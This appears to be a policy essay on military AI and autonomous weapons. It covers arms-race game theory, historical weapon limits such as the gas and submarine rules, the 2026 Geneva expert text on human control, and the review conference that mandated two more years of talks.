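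Now suppose that a state racing alone can expect accidents, such as software that fires on friendly aircraft or provokes a clash at sea, and that the harm from them cuts its payoff from 4 to 2. In game 2, each state does best by matching its rival, whether the rival races or holds back. Jervis calls this the Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story in which hunters can trap a stag only if nobody leaves his post to chase a rabbit.

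A state's best choice now depends on *p*, the probability it assigns to its rival holding back. Holding back is worth 3 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 3*p*. Racing is worth 2 with probability *p* and 1 otherwise, so its expected value is 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when 3*p* > 1 + *p*, or *p* > 1/2. A state that thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to hold back expects 1.8 from holding back and 1.6 from racing, so it holds back. At 40 per cent the figures are 1.2 and 1.4, so it races, even though it would prefer that both hold back.

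Game 3 raises the value of mutual restraint to 4, perhaps through shared economic benefits. The condition becomes 4*p* > 1 + *p*, and the threshold falls to 1/3. If mutual restraint pays R and racing alone pays T, with the other two payoffs unchanged, the threshold is 1/(1 + R − T), provided that mutual restraint pays more than racing alone. If racing alone still paid 4, raising mutual restraint from 3 to 4 would not stop a state from racing unless it were certain that its rival would hold back.

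Making restraint less dangerous lowers the threshold too. If the state that holds back alone in game 2 gets 0.5 instead of 0, the threshold also drops from 1/2 to 1/3. Jervis thought the fear of being exploited drove the dilemma more than anything else. He argued that states that can survive being cheated can wait for clear evidence before they respond. A country with missiles that would survive any first strike is in this position, which is one reason AI that threatens those missiles could do so much damage.

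Fear of disaster does not by itself bring restraint. Suppose that in game 1 both states expect mutual racing to end in catastrophe, with a payoff of −1 instead of 1. Racing is then the worse reply to a state that races, but it is still the better reply to a state that backs down. Restraint has the higher expected payoff only when 3*p* > 4*p* − (1 − *p*), which means the probability *p* that the rival backs down must be below 1/2. The more confident a state is that its rival will back down, the more it expects to gain by racing. This game is Chicken, and each player wants to convince the other that it will not back down. Two governments that both fear an AI-triggered war could each race because each believes the other fears it more.

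Playing game 1 repeatedly can change the result. Suppose each state holds back until the other races, then races in every later round. A state that races first gets 4 once and 1 in each round after that, while mutual restraint gives it 3 every round. It therefore has no reason to race first as long as each round matters to it at least a third as much as the one before. This works only if each state can detect when the other races and expects further rounds. A leader who believes that whoever wins the AI race wins permanently has little reason to care about later rounds.

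### What the game leaves out

Military AI involves more than two states. Suppose five states face the payoffs of game 2 and one racer is enough to spoil restraint for the rest. If four of them each have the same, independent chance of holding back, that chance must exceed 84 per cent before restraint is worthwhile for the fifth. Outsiders have undermined agreements between two powers before. The 1987 treaty banning American and Soviet ground-launched intermediate-range missiles did not bind China, and Russia began to complain about this in 2007. In 2014 the United States formally accused Russia of violating the treaty, and in 2019 it withdrew.

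Real states also differ in capability, so they rarely face the same payoffs. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 fixed the tonnage of British, American and Japanese warships in the ratio 5:5:3, with 1.75 each for France and Italy. The five governments wanted to freeze the existing balance and save money. Japan resented its share and let the limits lapse in 1936. States accept a freeze most easily when they are content with their position. With AI, it is also unclear what the parties would count.

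Finally, rivals may not know who is ahead. A state that thinks it is behind will want to catch up before it accepts limits, and both sides can think they are behind at the same time. During the First World War, American newspapers reported that France had poison gas shells. Scharre and Lamberth think these false reports may have helped spur Germany to develop its own gas.

### Is this an arms race?

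In an arms race, strictly defined, rivals build up their forces faster than they otherwise would because of each other. Britain and Germany did this with battleships before 1914. Part of military AI fits this definition. In Ukraine, each side changes its drones and jammers in response to the other's latest changes, and the leaders of both the United States and China speak of AI as something to win.

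Much else about military AI fits the idea of a race badly. Scharre and Lamberth compare AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which armies adopted along with everybody else. They expect many military uses other than weapons, such as predicting when vehicles need repair. Companies develop a great deal of AI for civilian customers and would continue to if the military rivalry ended. In 2022 Scharre and Lamberth also suspected that much of the hype did not match what armed forces were investing. The wars in Ukraine and Iran have since made military use far more visible, but that does not show that rivalry drives most of the spending.

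The word "race" may also shape policy. In Carnegie Council's podcast *AI & Warfare* (2024), Scharre and the interviewer Anja Kaspersen cautioned against applying analogies such as "arms race" and "deterrence" to these technologies. Xiao objects that American documents about "winning the AI race" have turned questions of efficiency and innovation into questions of national security. The Chinese plan's talk of commanding heights is similar. A race has a finish line and a single winner, so the image encourages leaders to treat a repeated game as a single round. Even people who worry about the contest use the word. CNAS (2022), the Washington think tank that published Scharre and Lamberth's work, headed part of its summary "Dangers of an AI Race".

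The term "arms race" therefore fits particular contests, such as the one over drones in Ukraine, better than military AI as a whole. But the security dilemma can operate without an arms race in the strict sense, as long as each government expects to be worse off if it alone holds back.

### Limits that held and limits that failed

Rivals have sometimes escaped the dilemma, even in wartime. Scharre and Lamberth studied attempts to limit weapons from antiquity onwards and asked why some worked. States must want a limit, which depends on how they weigh a weapon's military value against its perceived horror. The limit must also be workable, so the line between what is allowed and forbidden has to be clear, forces have to be able to obey it, rivals need some way to see whether others are obeying, and the number of states whose agreement is essential should be small. Military value matters most.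 Nuclear weapons are more horrible than gas, but the states that have them keep them because nothing else does the same job.

Four cases show how these conditions combine.

| Condition | Blinding lasers | Poison gas, Second World War | Bombing of cities | Submarine attacks on merchant ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Small, because armies may still dazzle | Small against soldiers with masks | Less than air forces expected | High |
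| Perceived horror | High | High | High | High |
| Clear line | Yes | Yes: no gas | No: targets inside cities were lawful | No: rules turned on each ship's conduct |
| Forces could obey | Yes | Yes | Rarely, with inaccurate bombers | Only by giving up stealth |
| Rivals could see breaches | Use would be visible | Use was visible | Attacks were visible, intentions were not | Sinkings were visible, circumstances often disputed |
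| States that mattered | Many | A few great powers | A few great powers | A few naval powers |
| Result | Has held | Largely held between powers able to retaliate | Collapsed in 1940 | Collapsed in both world wars |

Poison gas is the most instructive case because a limit on it first failed and then largely held. In 1899 European states banned projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. In April 1915, at Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened 5,730 canisters and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine to the French and British lines. Germany argued that the ban covered only projectiles, but soon both sides were firing gas shells too. Gas killed about 90,000 people during the war, less than 1 per cent of the dead, and had little effect on the outcome.

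In 1925 states agreed a wider ban on the use of gas, though many reserved the right to reply if an enemy used it first. The main powers entered the Second World War with large stocks and almost never used them against each other on the battlefield. They now knew that gas would bring retaliation without winning the war. The strategist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies could follow a rule of "no gas" without discussing it, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about where and how much. Governments could also keep the stocks under central control, so that no junior officer could break the rule by mistake. Fear of reprisal seems to have counted for more than the law, since Japan used gas in China, which had none, and Germany murdered prisoners with it in the death camps.

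The same governments failed to spare cities in the same war. In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany all accepted President Roosevelt's appeal not to bomb civilians. Germany then bombed Warsaw, arguing that the city had defences and the old rule protected only undefended ones. Hitler was more careful with Britain, which could hit back, and reserved the decision on terror attacks for himself. On the night of 24 August 1940 several German crews lost their way and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Germany began the Blitz. Because factories and railway yards inside cities were lawful targets, the limit depended on accurate aim, which crews could not manage in the dark, and a navigation error was enough to break it.

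Submarines had trouble following the law of the sea, which required a warship to warn a merchant vessel before sinking it and to provide for its crew's safety. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its only protection, and it had no room for survivors. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to fire on submarines that were clearly chasing them. Germany at first followed the rules, then alternated between attack and restraint, and declared unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917. At the Washington naval conference, Britain proposed a complete ban, but France and others replied that the problem was how crews used submarines. States restated the old rules in 1930 and 1936. When war began in 1939, Hitler ordered his submarines to obey them but began loosening the order within weeks. In 1941, the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan hours after the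 attack on Pearl Harbor.

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers avoided most of these problems. It bans laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness but allows lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily, so armies gave up little. The ban also depends on a weapon's purpose rather than on technical limits that new technology could have made obsolete. Scharre and Lamberth admit that the moral logic is odd, since the law lets a soldier kill an enemy whom it forbids him to blind with such a weapon.

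The comparison between gas and bombing is the most persuasive of these, because the same leaders feared and condemned both in the same war. It is imperfect, though, because air forces had spent two decades preparing to bomb from the air and believed it would break an enemy's morale, while few generals still expected much from gas. Scharre and Lamberth also drew their conditions from the same history, so these cases cannot test them independently. The conditions are not strict requirements either. American and Soviet treaties on nuclear missiles contained complicated rules and still worked for years, with only two parties to satisfy and no war under way.

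For AI, the history favours limits on particular uses over a general ban. Scharre and Lamberth write that "no AI" would have been as unworkable as a promise in the 1890s to fight without industry. They advise that rules made before a technology matures should address what a weapon is for, since nobody can predict its technical details. Acting early is easier because armies resist giving up what they already depend on, but this advantage has shrunk since 2022 as armed forces have begun using AI in the wars in Iran and Ukraine.

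Jamming could make a rule on human control fail as the submarine rules did. If the rule required constant contact with an operator, a crew under heavy jamming would have to ground its drones or break the rule, much as submarine captains had to surface or ignore the law.

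## What rules for autonomous weapons are on the table?

The diplomats in Geneva knew that a rule requiring constant contact with an operator would fail if communications were jammed. Their July 2026 draft made clear that human control need not be constant or direct, as Norway's delegate noted in the United Nations transcript of 1 September. The text the experts adopted three days later follows the two-tier approach, which bans some autonomous weapons outright and restricts the rest.

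A year earlier, the *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) had called this approach "widely supported". That support is a limited achievement, because a government can accept two tiers and put almost nothing in the first. The United States opposes a new treaty, yet its delegate said on 3 September that the draft dealt well with both prohibitions and regulation, according to the United Nations transcript.

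Israel's Harpy is a munition that attacks any radar matching its stored library. The proposals differ on whether, and under what conditions, a crew may launch a weapon like it to circle over a front line for two hours.

### Which weapons the rules would cover

The experts worked from a "rolling text" that their chair revised from 2024 onwards. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some observers worried that the word "identify" could narrow the December 2025 version's description of an autonomous weapon. A government might argue, for example, that the crew identified the targets when it loaded the target library, and that the munition only finds them. A new clause was meant to prevent this by stating that a weapon still fits the description even if a person sets the parameters of its targets.

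Under the chair's recorded understanding, a weapon that selects its own targets within a class counts as autonomous, and this includes one that hunts radars. Some delegations wanted the description of autonomous weapons to depend on a system's purpose or primary function, but the group did not adopt their proposals, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. The description would therefore cover a drone sold as remotely piloted if its software could also hunt for targets on its own, and a ship's gun that the crew usually fires by hand but can switch to automatic.

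The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) called the July draft's description workable and urged governments not to narrow it. The wide scope is easier for governments to accept because a weapon can be covered without being banned, and because a clause allows the description to be changed later.

### What the text bans

The December draft banned the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering, or otherwise cannot be used lawfully. It also banned using autonomous weapons to attack civilians, or in situations where people cannot anticipate and limit the weapons' effects as the law requires. Humanitarian law already prohibits all of these acts, whatever the weapon.

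The ban on effects that people cannot anticipate still adds to the general prohibition on indiscriminate attacks, because it gives commanders a specific question to ask about a particular machine: can we predict what it will do? The answer depends on the circumstances. A crew might be able to predict what the radar hunter will do over open sea but not over a town.

The December draft included a paragraph prohibiting states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully, but the chair removed it on 3 September. Some delegations, which he did not name, rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. He suggested that later negotiations could return to the matter. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the removal, and Armenia wanted the text to address the risk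 that transferred weapons end up in the wrong hands.

The paragraph was flawed, though, because it let states keep a minimum number of banned weapons for training and for developing countermeasures. The chair took this idea from the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Acheson reports complaints that he left out that treaty's reporting duties, and one participant wanted the whole paragraph deleted. The 1925 agreement on poison gas shows that a ban that covers only use can work, but a government has reason to keep a stockpile if its rivals can lawfully keep theirs.

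### How people would keep control

Belgium's delegate recalled that many governments had started from "meaningful human control" and had already compromised by accepting "human judgement and control". The United States would not accept "human control" and in March 2026 proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Pakistan's delegate later objected that a diligent commander would satisfy a standard of care whatever the weapon could do, because care describes how a person behaves, while control requires the ability to act on the weapon.

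The adopted text refers to "control and human judgment". Israel had objected that the old order, with judgment first, suggested continuous control over a weapon in operation. Pakistan replied that "control" without the adjective "human" could be read as allowing a machine to control itself. China also preferred the old order, and its delegate argued that judgment is part of control.

The debate was about when a person must be able to act. Ireland proposed that people must remain able to give effect to their judgement throughout the system's operation. Singapore answered that an air-defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, and Finland pointed out that every weapon has a point after which nobody can call off the attack. Norway read the Irish wording more modestly, to mean that if the law requires a new judgement because circumstances have changed, people must be able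 to apply it to the weapon at that moment. Israel wanted the text to require a lawful outcome without prescribing how people reach it.

The chair offered a sentence that let people exercise control "directly or indirectly". The year before, he had asked governments whether people could control the system before it selects its target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Sri Lanka called the word "indirect" a loophole that would reduce control to programming before the mission. The crew controls the radar hunter this way, through its library, search area and two-hour limit.

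The version that delegations debated on 1 September listed four practical measures:

- a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations;
- limits on the scale of the operation, including the types of targets, duration and area;
- no substantial change to the mission's parameters unless a person makes or authorises it;
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon in time.

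The December draft had also listed a limit on the number of attacks a weapon may carry out by itself, which was later deleted. Denmark welcomed the deletion, while Nigeria, Norway, the Red Cross and other critics in the United Nations transcript asked for the limit to be restored. Norway argued that a weapon's results stay closer to what the commander intended if it needs fresh permission after a set number of strikes.

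China wanted to cut further, keeping only the limits on types of targets and dropping those on scale, duration and area. Its delegate said that forces can meet the duties of distinction and precaution in different ways on different battlefields. Yet in its 2023 report, summarised by Digital Watch, the group had already said that states should limit targets, duration and scope. The chair told delegates that his revised paragraph was in essence the 2023 language with clarifications, so three years of talks had produced little new on these limits.

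None of the measures contains a number. The Red Cross pointed out that the list set no maximum area or time, so the same wording applies to a munition that circles for two hours and one that circles for two days. Governments also disagree about whether the list is binding. Canada, Australia and Israel treated it as a set of tools to use as circumstances require, while Bangladesh and the Red Cross wanted a compulsory minimum. Norway praised the chair's introductory words because they made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. That wording helped to produce agreement, but it leaves unclear whether a commander must set a time limit.

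### Testing, legal review and responsibility

A legal review checks, before a weapon enters service, whether its use would break international law. The December draft said only that states "should" carry out such reviews. In Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a speaker for the campaign coalition argued that the measures on reviews and testing should become requirements. The text later grew stronger on this point, and Turkey's statement on the evening of the adoption lists the paragraph on legal reviews among those that use "must".

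The paragraph may have little practical effect. The chair had reworded it to accommodate states' different legal obligations. Turkey has not joined the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires legal reviews of new weapons, so under Turkey's own reading of "must" the paragraph may create no new obligation for it.

The December draft also called for realistic simulations, operator training, and steps to counter data bias and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. By July the experts had added that a weapon's operation should be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Some delegations objected that these were not agreed legal terms. On 3 September the chair kept them but clarified what they meant in this context. Explaining why the radar hunter attacked is fairly simple, because a technician can compare the signal with the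 library, but explaining an attack is much harder when a neural network picks out vehicles from video.

On responsibility, the December draft required states to have internal mechanisms for investigating incidents and a chain of command through which individuals could be held to account. China objected to the word "responsible" as subjective and said that how a state handles its legal obligations is an internal affair. The chair later shortened one of the closing paragraphs to avoid interfering in "internal matters", but did not say who had asked him to.

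Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had forced deletions and "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The paragraph numbers partly support this. The clause on mission parameters moved from paragraph 37 to paragraph 36 between 3 September and the following evening, so negotiators seem to have cut or merged another paragraph in that time. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the head of Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. In the debates, Israel and China also asked for looser wording, and the United States wanted some of the wording tighter.

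The United States got the wording it wanted on which law applies. Pakistan and Bangladesh wanted a reference to international law as a whole, so that human rights law and state responsibility would clearly be covered. The American delegation proposed "rules of international law applicable in armed conflict", and the chair's summary of the adopted text uses nearly the same phrase. Norway thought the two versions meant much the same thing, since human rights law can apply in war.

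### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC supported the July draft as a basis for negotiating a treaty but wanted more. Since 2021 it has asked governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would limit the types of target, duration, area and scale of use for all others, confine them to situations such as those without civilians, and require supervision that lets a person step in.

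Its August paper proposed treaty language for the missing parts. One new paragraph would ban weapons set off by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", wording close to the 1997 treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ban would also cover any weapon whose target profile represents a person. A weapon that recognises tanks would remain legal, even if it killed the crew inside.

The ICRC gives three reasons for the ban. Sensors can hardly tell an active fighter from one who is wounded or surrendering. Police forces could use the same weapons, although human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort. Armed groups or criminals could also obtain or modify them. Limiting the weapons to areas without civilians, such as a mined strip between two armies, would address the risk to civilians but not the problem of surrender, because soldiers try to give up in such places too.

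The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, warships and military radars. To explain why, the Red Cross gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops in the morning and passengers in the afternoon. The bus is a lawful target only while the army is using it, and a munition that recognises buses cannot distinguish between these uses. The chair's earlier drafts contained such a restriction, but the July draft did not.

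The restriction would affect some forces more than others. An armed group that moves its fighters in ordinary vans has few objects that are military by nature, so its opponent would gain little from autonomous weapons, while a regular army with tanks could still be attacked with them. An army could also avoid autonomous attacks on its supplies by moving them in civilian lorries. Opponents could still attack these vans and lorries with weapons that people aim, but not at the speed and scale that make autonomous weapons attractive.

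Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) likewise calls for a ban on weapons that target people. It warns that the talks have focused so heavily on legal compliance that they may neglect the broader importance of human control. This objection is moral as well as legal, since on this view it would be wrong for a machine to kill people without a human decision even if it never broke the law.

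### Does existing law suffice?

The United States and Russia argue that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, according to *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026). Israel took the same position in the September debate. On this view, humanitarian law applies to every weapon and already forbids indiscriminate ones. Human control helps forces obey that law but is not a separate duty under it. Rules written for one technology could also stop armies from using machines that make fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

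The American delegate said that the rules on attacks always require a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and measures to limit civilian harm. He thought the chair's wording on limiting effects was too weak, because it required only that people "can" limit them. He would require other measures, such as watching the weapon or calling it off, only "to the extent feasible". He also argued that the law sets no abstract time limit on a weapon's operation.

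Under the American wording, the duty to recall a weapon depends on what is "feasible", a term humanitarian law already uses for precautions in attack. A crew would have no duty to recall a munition without a radio link, because it could not do so. But whoever designed or bought the weapon chose to leave out the link. Unless the rule also covers that choice, a state can reduce its duties by building weapons that nobody can recall.

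Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for new prohibitions or restrictions and said that autonomous weapons could bring significant humanitarian advantages. He accepted that human control is important but said that each state should decide for itself what form it takes.

Governments that want new rules answer that existing law could leave gaps in accountability when a machine selects the target. Austria fears that different national interpretations will undermine the law. Pakistan argues that the safeguards should be judged by whether they meet present dangers, not by whether their wording already appears in humanitarian law.

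The case for relying on existing law is strongest for weapons that nobody can aim, since every party already accepts that they are illegal. It is weakest on whether a person must be satisfied at launch that every possible strike would be lawful. Sari and the Red Cross disagree on this, though both claim to be applying the law as it stands. Unless governments write down an answer, each armed force can adopt the reading that suits it. Blinding lasers offer a precedent, because states banned them by name in 1995 even though the law already forbade unnecessary suffering.

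The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says that existing law already requires control over a weapon's effects. If so, a treaty would only make that duty clearer, which slightly weakens the case for one. The ICRC describes its proposed ban on targeting people and its restriction of targets to military objects as additional to existing law. These are the parts that would require armed forces to give up something the law now allows.

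### What China would ban

China has called for a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons since 2018, but it defines them very narrowly. In a 2022 working paper, it divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones and listed five basic characteristics of the unacceptable kind: they are lethal, they operate without human intervention throughout the task, nobody can stop them once they have started, they kill regardless of conditions and targets, and they learn on their own in ways that exceed human expectations.

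If a weapon must have all five characteristics, the ban covers almost nothing. A designer could escape it by adding an off switch or by freezing the software before launch. An army has little use for a weapon that it cannot stop and that kills indiscriminately, and humanitarian law already forbids such a weapon. The paper describes the five as basic characteristics and leaves room for others, so China could widen the list. As written, the ban would allow a drone that hunts for people on its own if its operators could call it back.

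The paper's description of acceptable weapons is much stricter, requiring that people always control them and can suspend them at any time. Many weapons therefore fall between the two categories. For example, a munition that loses its radio link does not meet this description, but it also lacks the features that would make it unacceptable. China did not resolve this in 2026, when its delegate proposed that developers build in self-destruction or deactivation "as needed".

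### The radar hunter under each proposal

Under the September 2026 text, the crew may launch the munition if they can anticipate and limit its effects. Suppose that 90 minutes after launch, a mobile radar drives into the courtyard of an apartment block and switches on. The munition detects only the radar signal. Whether the crew should have foreseen this depends on the terrain and on how the enemy usually behaves. The text sets no specific time limit.

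The Red Cross would accept radars as targets because they are military by nature. But at launch, the crew would have to be satisfied about every strike the weapon could then make, which is realistic over the sea or an empty plain. Near a town, the crew would probably have to shorten the flight, shrink the area or not launch. The crew would also need a way to intervene after launch, which enemy jamming could block.

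The American approach would require the crew to assess the expected harm to civilians and reduce it where feasible. If a link were available, someone might have to call off the dive on the courtyard. Without a link, the attack could still be lawful if the assessment before launch was sound. Russia would let the state that launches the munition choose the form of control. China's 2022 list would not forbid the munition, because it attacks only signals in its library and does not learn new ones.

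The differences become clearer when the crew changes the target. For example, an airport radar may become a lawful target if it also guides the enemy's air defences.

| Proposal | Enemy air-defence radars | Airport radar that guides enemy air defences | People carrying rifles |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 text | Lawful if the crew can anticipate and limit the effects | Same test, harder to meet | No specific ban; same test, very hard to meet |
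| Red Cross proposal | Lawful within strict limits on place, time and supervision | Unlawful, because the radar is not military by nature | Unlawful everywhere |
| United States | Lawful after an assessment; no fixed time limit | Depends on the case | Depends on the case |
| Russia | Existing law; each state decides the form of control | Same | Same |
| China's 2022 list | Not "unacceptable" | Not "unacceptable" | Not "unacceptable" unless the weapon has the other listed features |

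None of the proposals specifically protects the radars that warn a nuclear power of incoming missiles. These radars are military by nature and often far from towns, so even the Red Cross rules could permit autonomous weapons to attack them.

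## Why is there still no mandate to negotiate a treaty?

The September text had gaps, but it gave governments something to negotiate from. When they met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 for the Seventh Review Conference of the CCW, a clear majority wanted to begin work on a treaty. The conference instead agreed to two more years of expert talks, without deciding whether the result will be legally binding. The main reason is the convention's consensus rule, which let Russia block work on a treaty. Other governments were also sceptical, but because Russia held out to the end, they never had to show how far they would have gone to stop that work.

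Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the convention since 2014. According to Digital Watch, they held three informal expert meetings before setting up the Group of Governmental Experts in 2016. In 2023 they told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", and the September text is the result.

### One objection is enough

The parties to the convention decide such questions by consensus, so a single delegation can block a text at any stage. The 2023 mandate, reproduced in the UN's *Final report* (2025) on that year's meeting of the parties, required the experts to draft their elements and adopt their report by consensus. The report then went to a conference that also decides by consensus.

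The consensus rule applies equally to every government, but it favours those content with the status quo. The experts' mandate ran out in 2026, and the talks would have lapsed if the conference had agreed on nothing. A lapse would have hurt the governments that wanted a treaty and done Russia little harm, so the majority had a reason to accept almost any text. Russia had a weaker reason to accept one, because a collapse would have encouraged the others to write a treaty somewhere it had no veto. This is probably why the conference ended with a limited mandate instead of none.

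Five years earlier, the experts had similarly spent months on an ambitious draft and then failed to agree on any recommendations. Acheson (2021), in *From “constructive ambiguity” to unambiguous destruction*, blamed the failure on "the tyranny of consensus". The review conference that followed told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", wording that Stop Killer Robots called ambiguous.

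Supporters of strict rules have used the veto as well. In 2011 the United States and other large producers backed a CCW protocol that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. About 50 governments, most of them committed to a complete ban, rejected it, and the protocol failed.

Even routine business depends on agreement. In September 2025 three regional groups told the convention's support staff that they could not find anyone to chair that year's meeting of the parties. Uganda's ambassador agreed to do it on the understanding that the meeting would last one day and include no general debate. The meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will.

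### Five days in Geneva

Governments arrived in November with incompatible plans. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports, and wanted them finished within a year. Peru proposed two years of negotiations on a protocol. Britain, France and Germany would have left the legal form open. In early October the United States had suggested a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. Russia did not want any negotiations.

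Accounts conflict on whether Britain, France and Germany oppose a binding law. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian retelling of a report in The Guardian, lists them among the countries that opposed one, but also says that European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were open to one. In 2025 France and Germany had also joined Brazil's 42-country statement of readiness to negotiate, but Britain had not, according to the UN list of sponsors. That statement did not specify a binding instrument, so the evidence suggests a wish to postpone the legal question more than outright opposition.

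Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. Excélsior had reported beforehand that Russia was fighting over procedure to stop the European Union from denouncing the war in Ukraine at the conference, so the dispute was not only about autonomous weapons. The organisers cancelled some formal meetings, the Cyprus Mail reported, and delegates did much of the bargaining behind closed doors. Several states that have not joined the convention could not take part. On the last day, the delegation of Egypt, which signed the convention but never ratified it, shouted at the conference president in protest. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, regretted that the procedural disputes had also prevented a review of how well the parties were following the existing rules.

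The wording weakened step by step over the last two days. The table is based on *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the conference president, Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, confirmed the last change of verb.

| Time | Task in the draft mandate |
|---|---|
| Earlier in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
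| Thursday evening | The same, with the operative wording in square brackets, which mark text still in dispute. "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to specify and codify existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | Work on a "protocol", then on an instrument presumed to become one, then on an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
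| About 2.00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3.30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

By two in the morning the majority had already given up the binding form, but Russia still objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Delegates privately suspected a tactic, since a negotiator who claims that the government at home has ruled out a concession is hard to bargain with, and the other delegations kept moving towards the Russian position. Outsiders cannot tell whether Moscow really had refused.

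Diplomats quoted by The Guardian said that, of the two main opponents, Russia had obstructed the talks deliberately, while the United States had looked for a text that everyone could accept. The Americans had wanted five years and a promise that the result would not be binding, but they accepted two years and left the question of legal force open. It is not known whether the United States would have vetoed a binding mandate on its own.

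### What "elaborate" commits governments to

The change of verb may matter less than the other losses, although it attracted the most attention. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, acting on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and governments finished that treaty in 2024. The word "convention" in its mandate made clear that the committee was writing a treaty. The 2026 mandate refers only to "an instrument", which could be a political declaration.

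Still, each mandate has been a little more definite than the one before. The experts had to work on "possible measures" after 2021 and on "elements of an instrument" after 2023, and now they have to produce the instrument itself.

They have until 2028. They may also recommend what legal status the instrument should have, including whether it should become a protocol, A News reported. Thöni said the talks would clarify which weapons can be prohibited under humanitarian law and which can only be regulated, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts did much of that sorting in their September text, so the new work is mostly to settle the disputes they left unresolved and the instrument's legal force. Each of those decisions will again need consensus.

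Nakamitsu said, correctly, that the path to a binding instrument remains open, but the path to a non-binding one is just as open. In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross called for governments to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026. Guterres leaves office at the end of the year with that deadline missed. A diplomat from a country that favours new laws told reporters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse", which seems fair, since the alternative that night was no mandate at all.

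### Seventy, ninety-eight or 163 states

Published counts of the states that want a treaty vary widely because they measure different positions. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states in August that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, 66 of them parties to the convention. On the day the experts finished, its monitoring arm, Automated Decision Research, still put the total at over 70 in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A government could be on that list without having decided that the result of negotiations should be binding.

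At the midpoint of the November conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a different count, close to the "around 100" or "more than 100" in press reports. The campaign wants the number to be high, and governments often phrase their support vaguely, so the total depends on how generously someone reads their statements. Even if all 98 are parties to the convention, they make up 77 per cent of its 128 members, which would win almost any vote but is not enough when decisions require consensus.

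The First Committee of the UN General Assembly deals with disarmament, includes every UN member and decides by majority. On 29 October 2026 it voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution urging negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained.

Austria put forward the first such resolution in 2023. Since then, each resolution has gone first to the committee and then to the full Assembly. Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* describes this process for 2024. The committee's total for 2025 is from Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

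| Year | Main request | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Full Assembly (for–against–abstaining) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report by the secretary-general on states' views | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | Informal consultations in New York, open to all UN members | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | Completion of the experts' elements, "with a view to future negotiations" | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
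| 2026 | Negotiation of an instrument | 163–5–9 | Usually votes in December |

Small differences between these totals mean little, because delegations are sometimes absent. In 2023, the same resolution received 12 fewer votes in favor in the Assembly than in committee. But support has stayed at about the same level while the resolutions have moved from requesting a report to requesting negotiations, which is a gain for the treaty's supporters.

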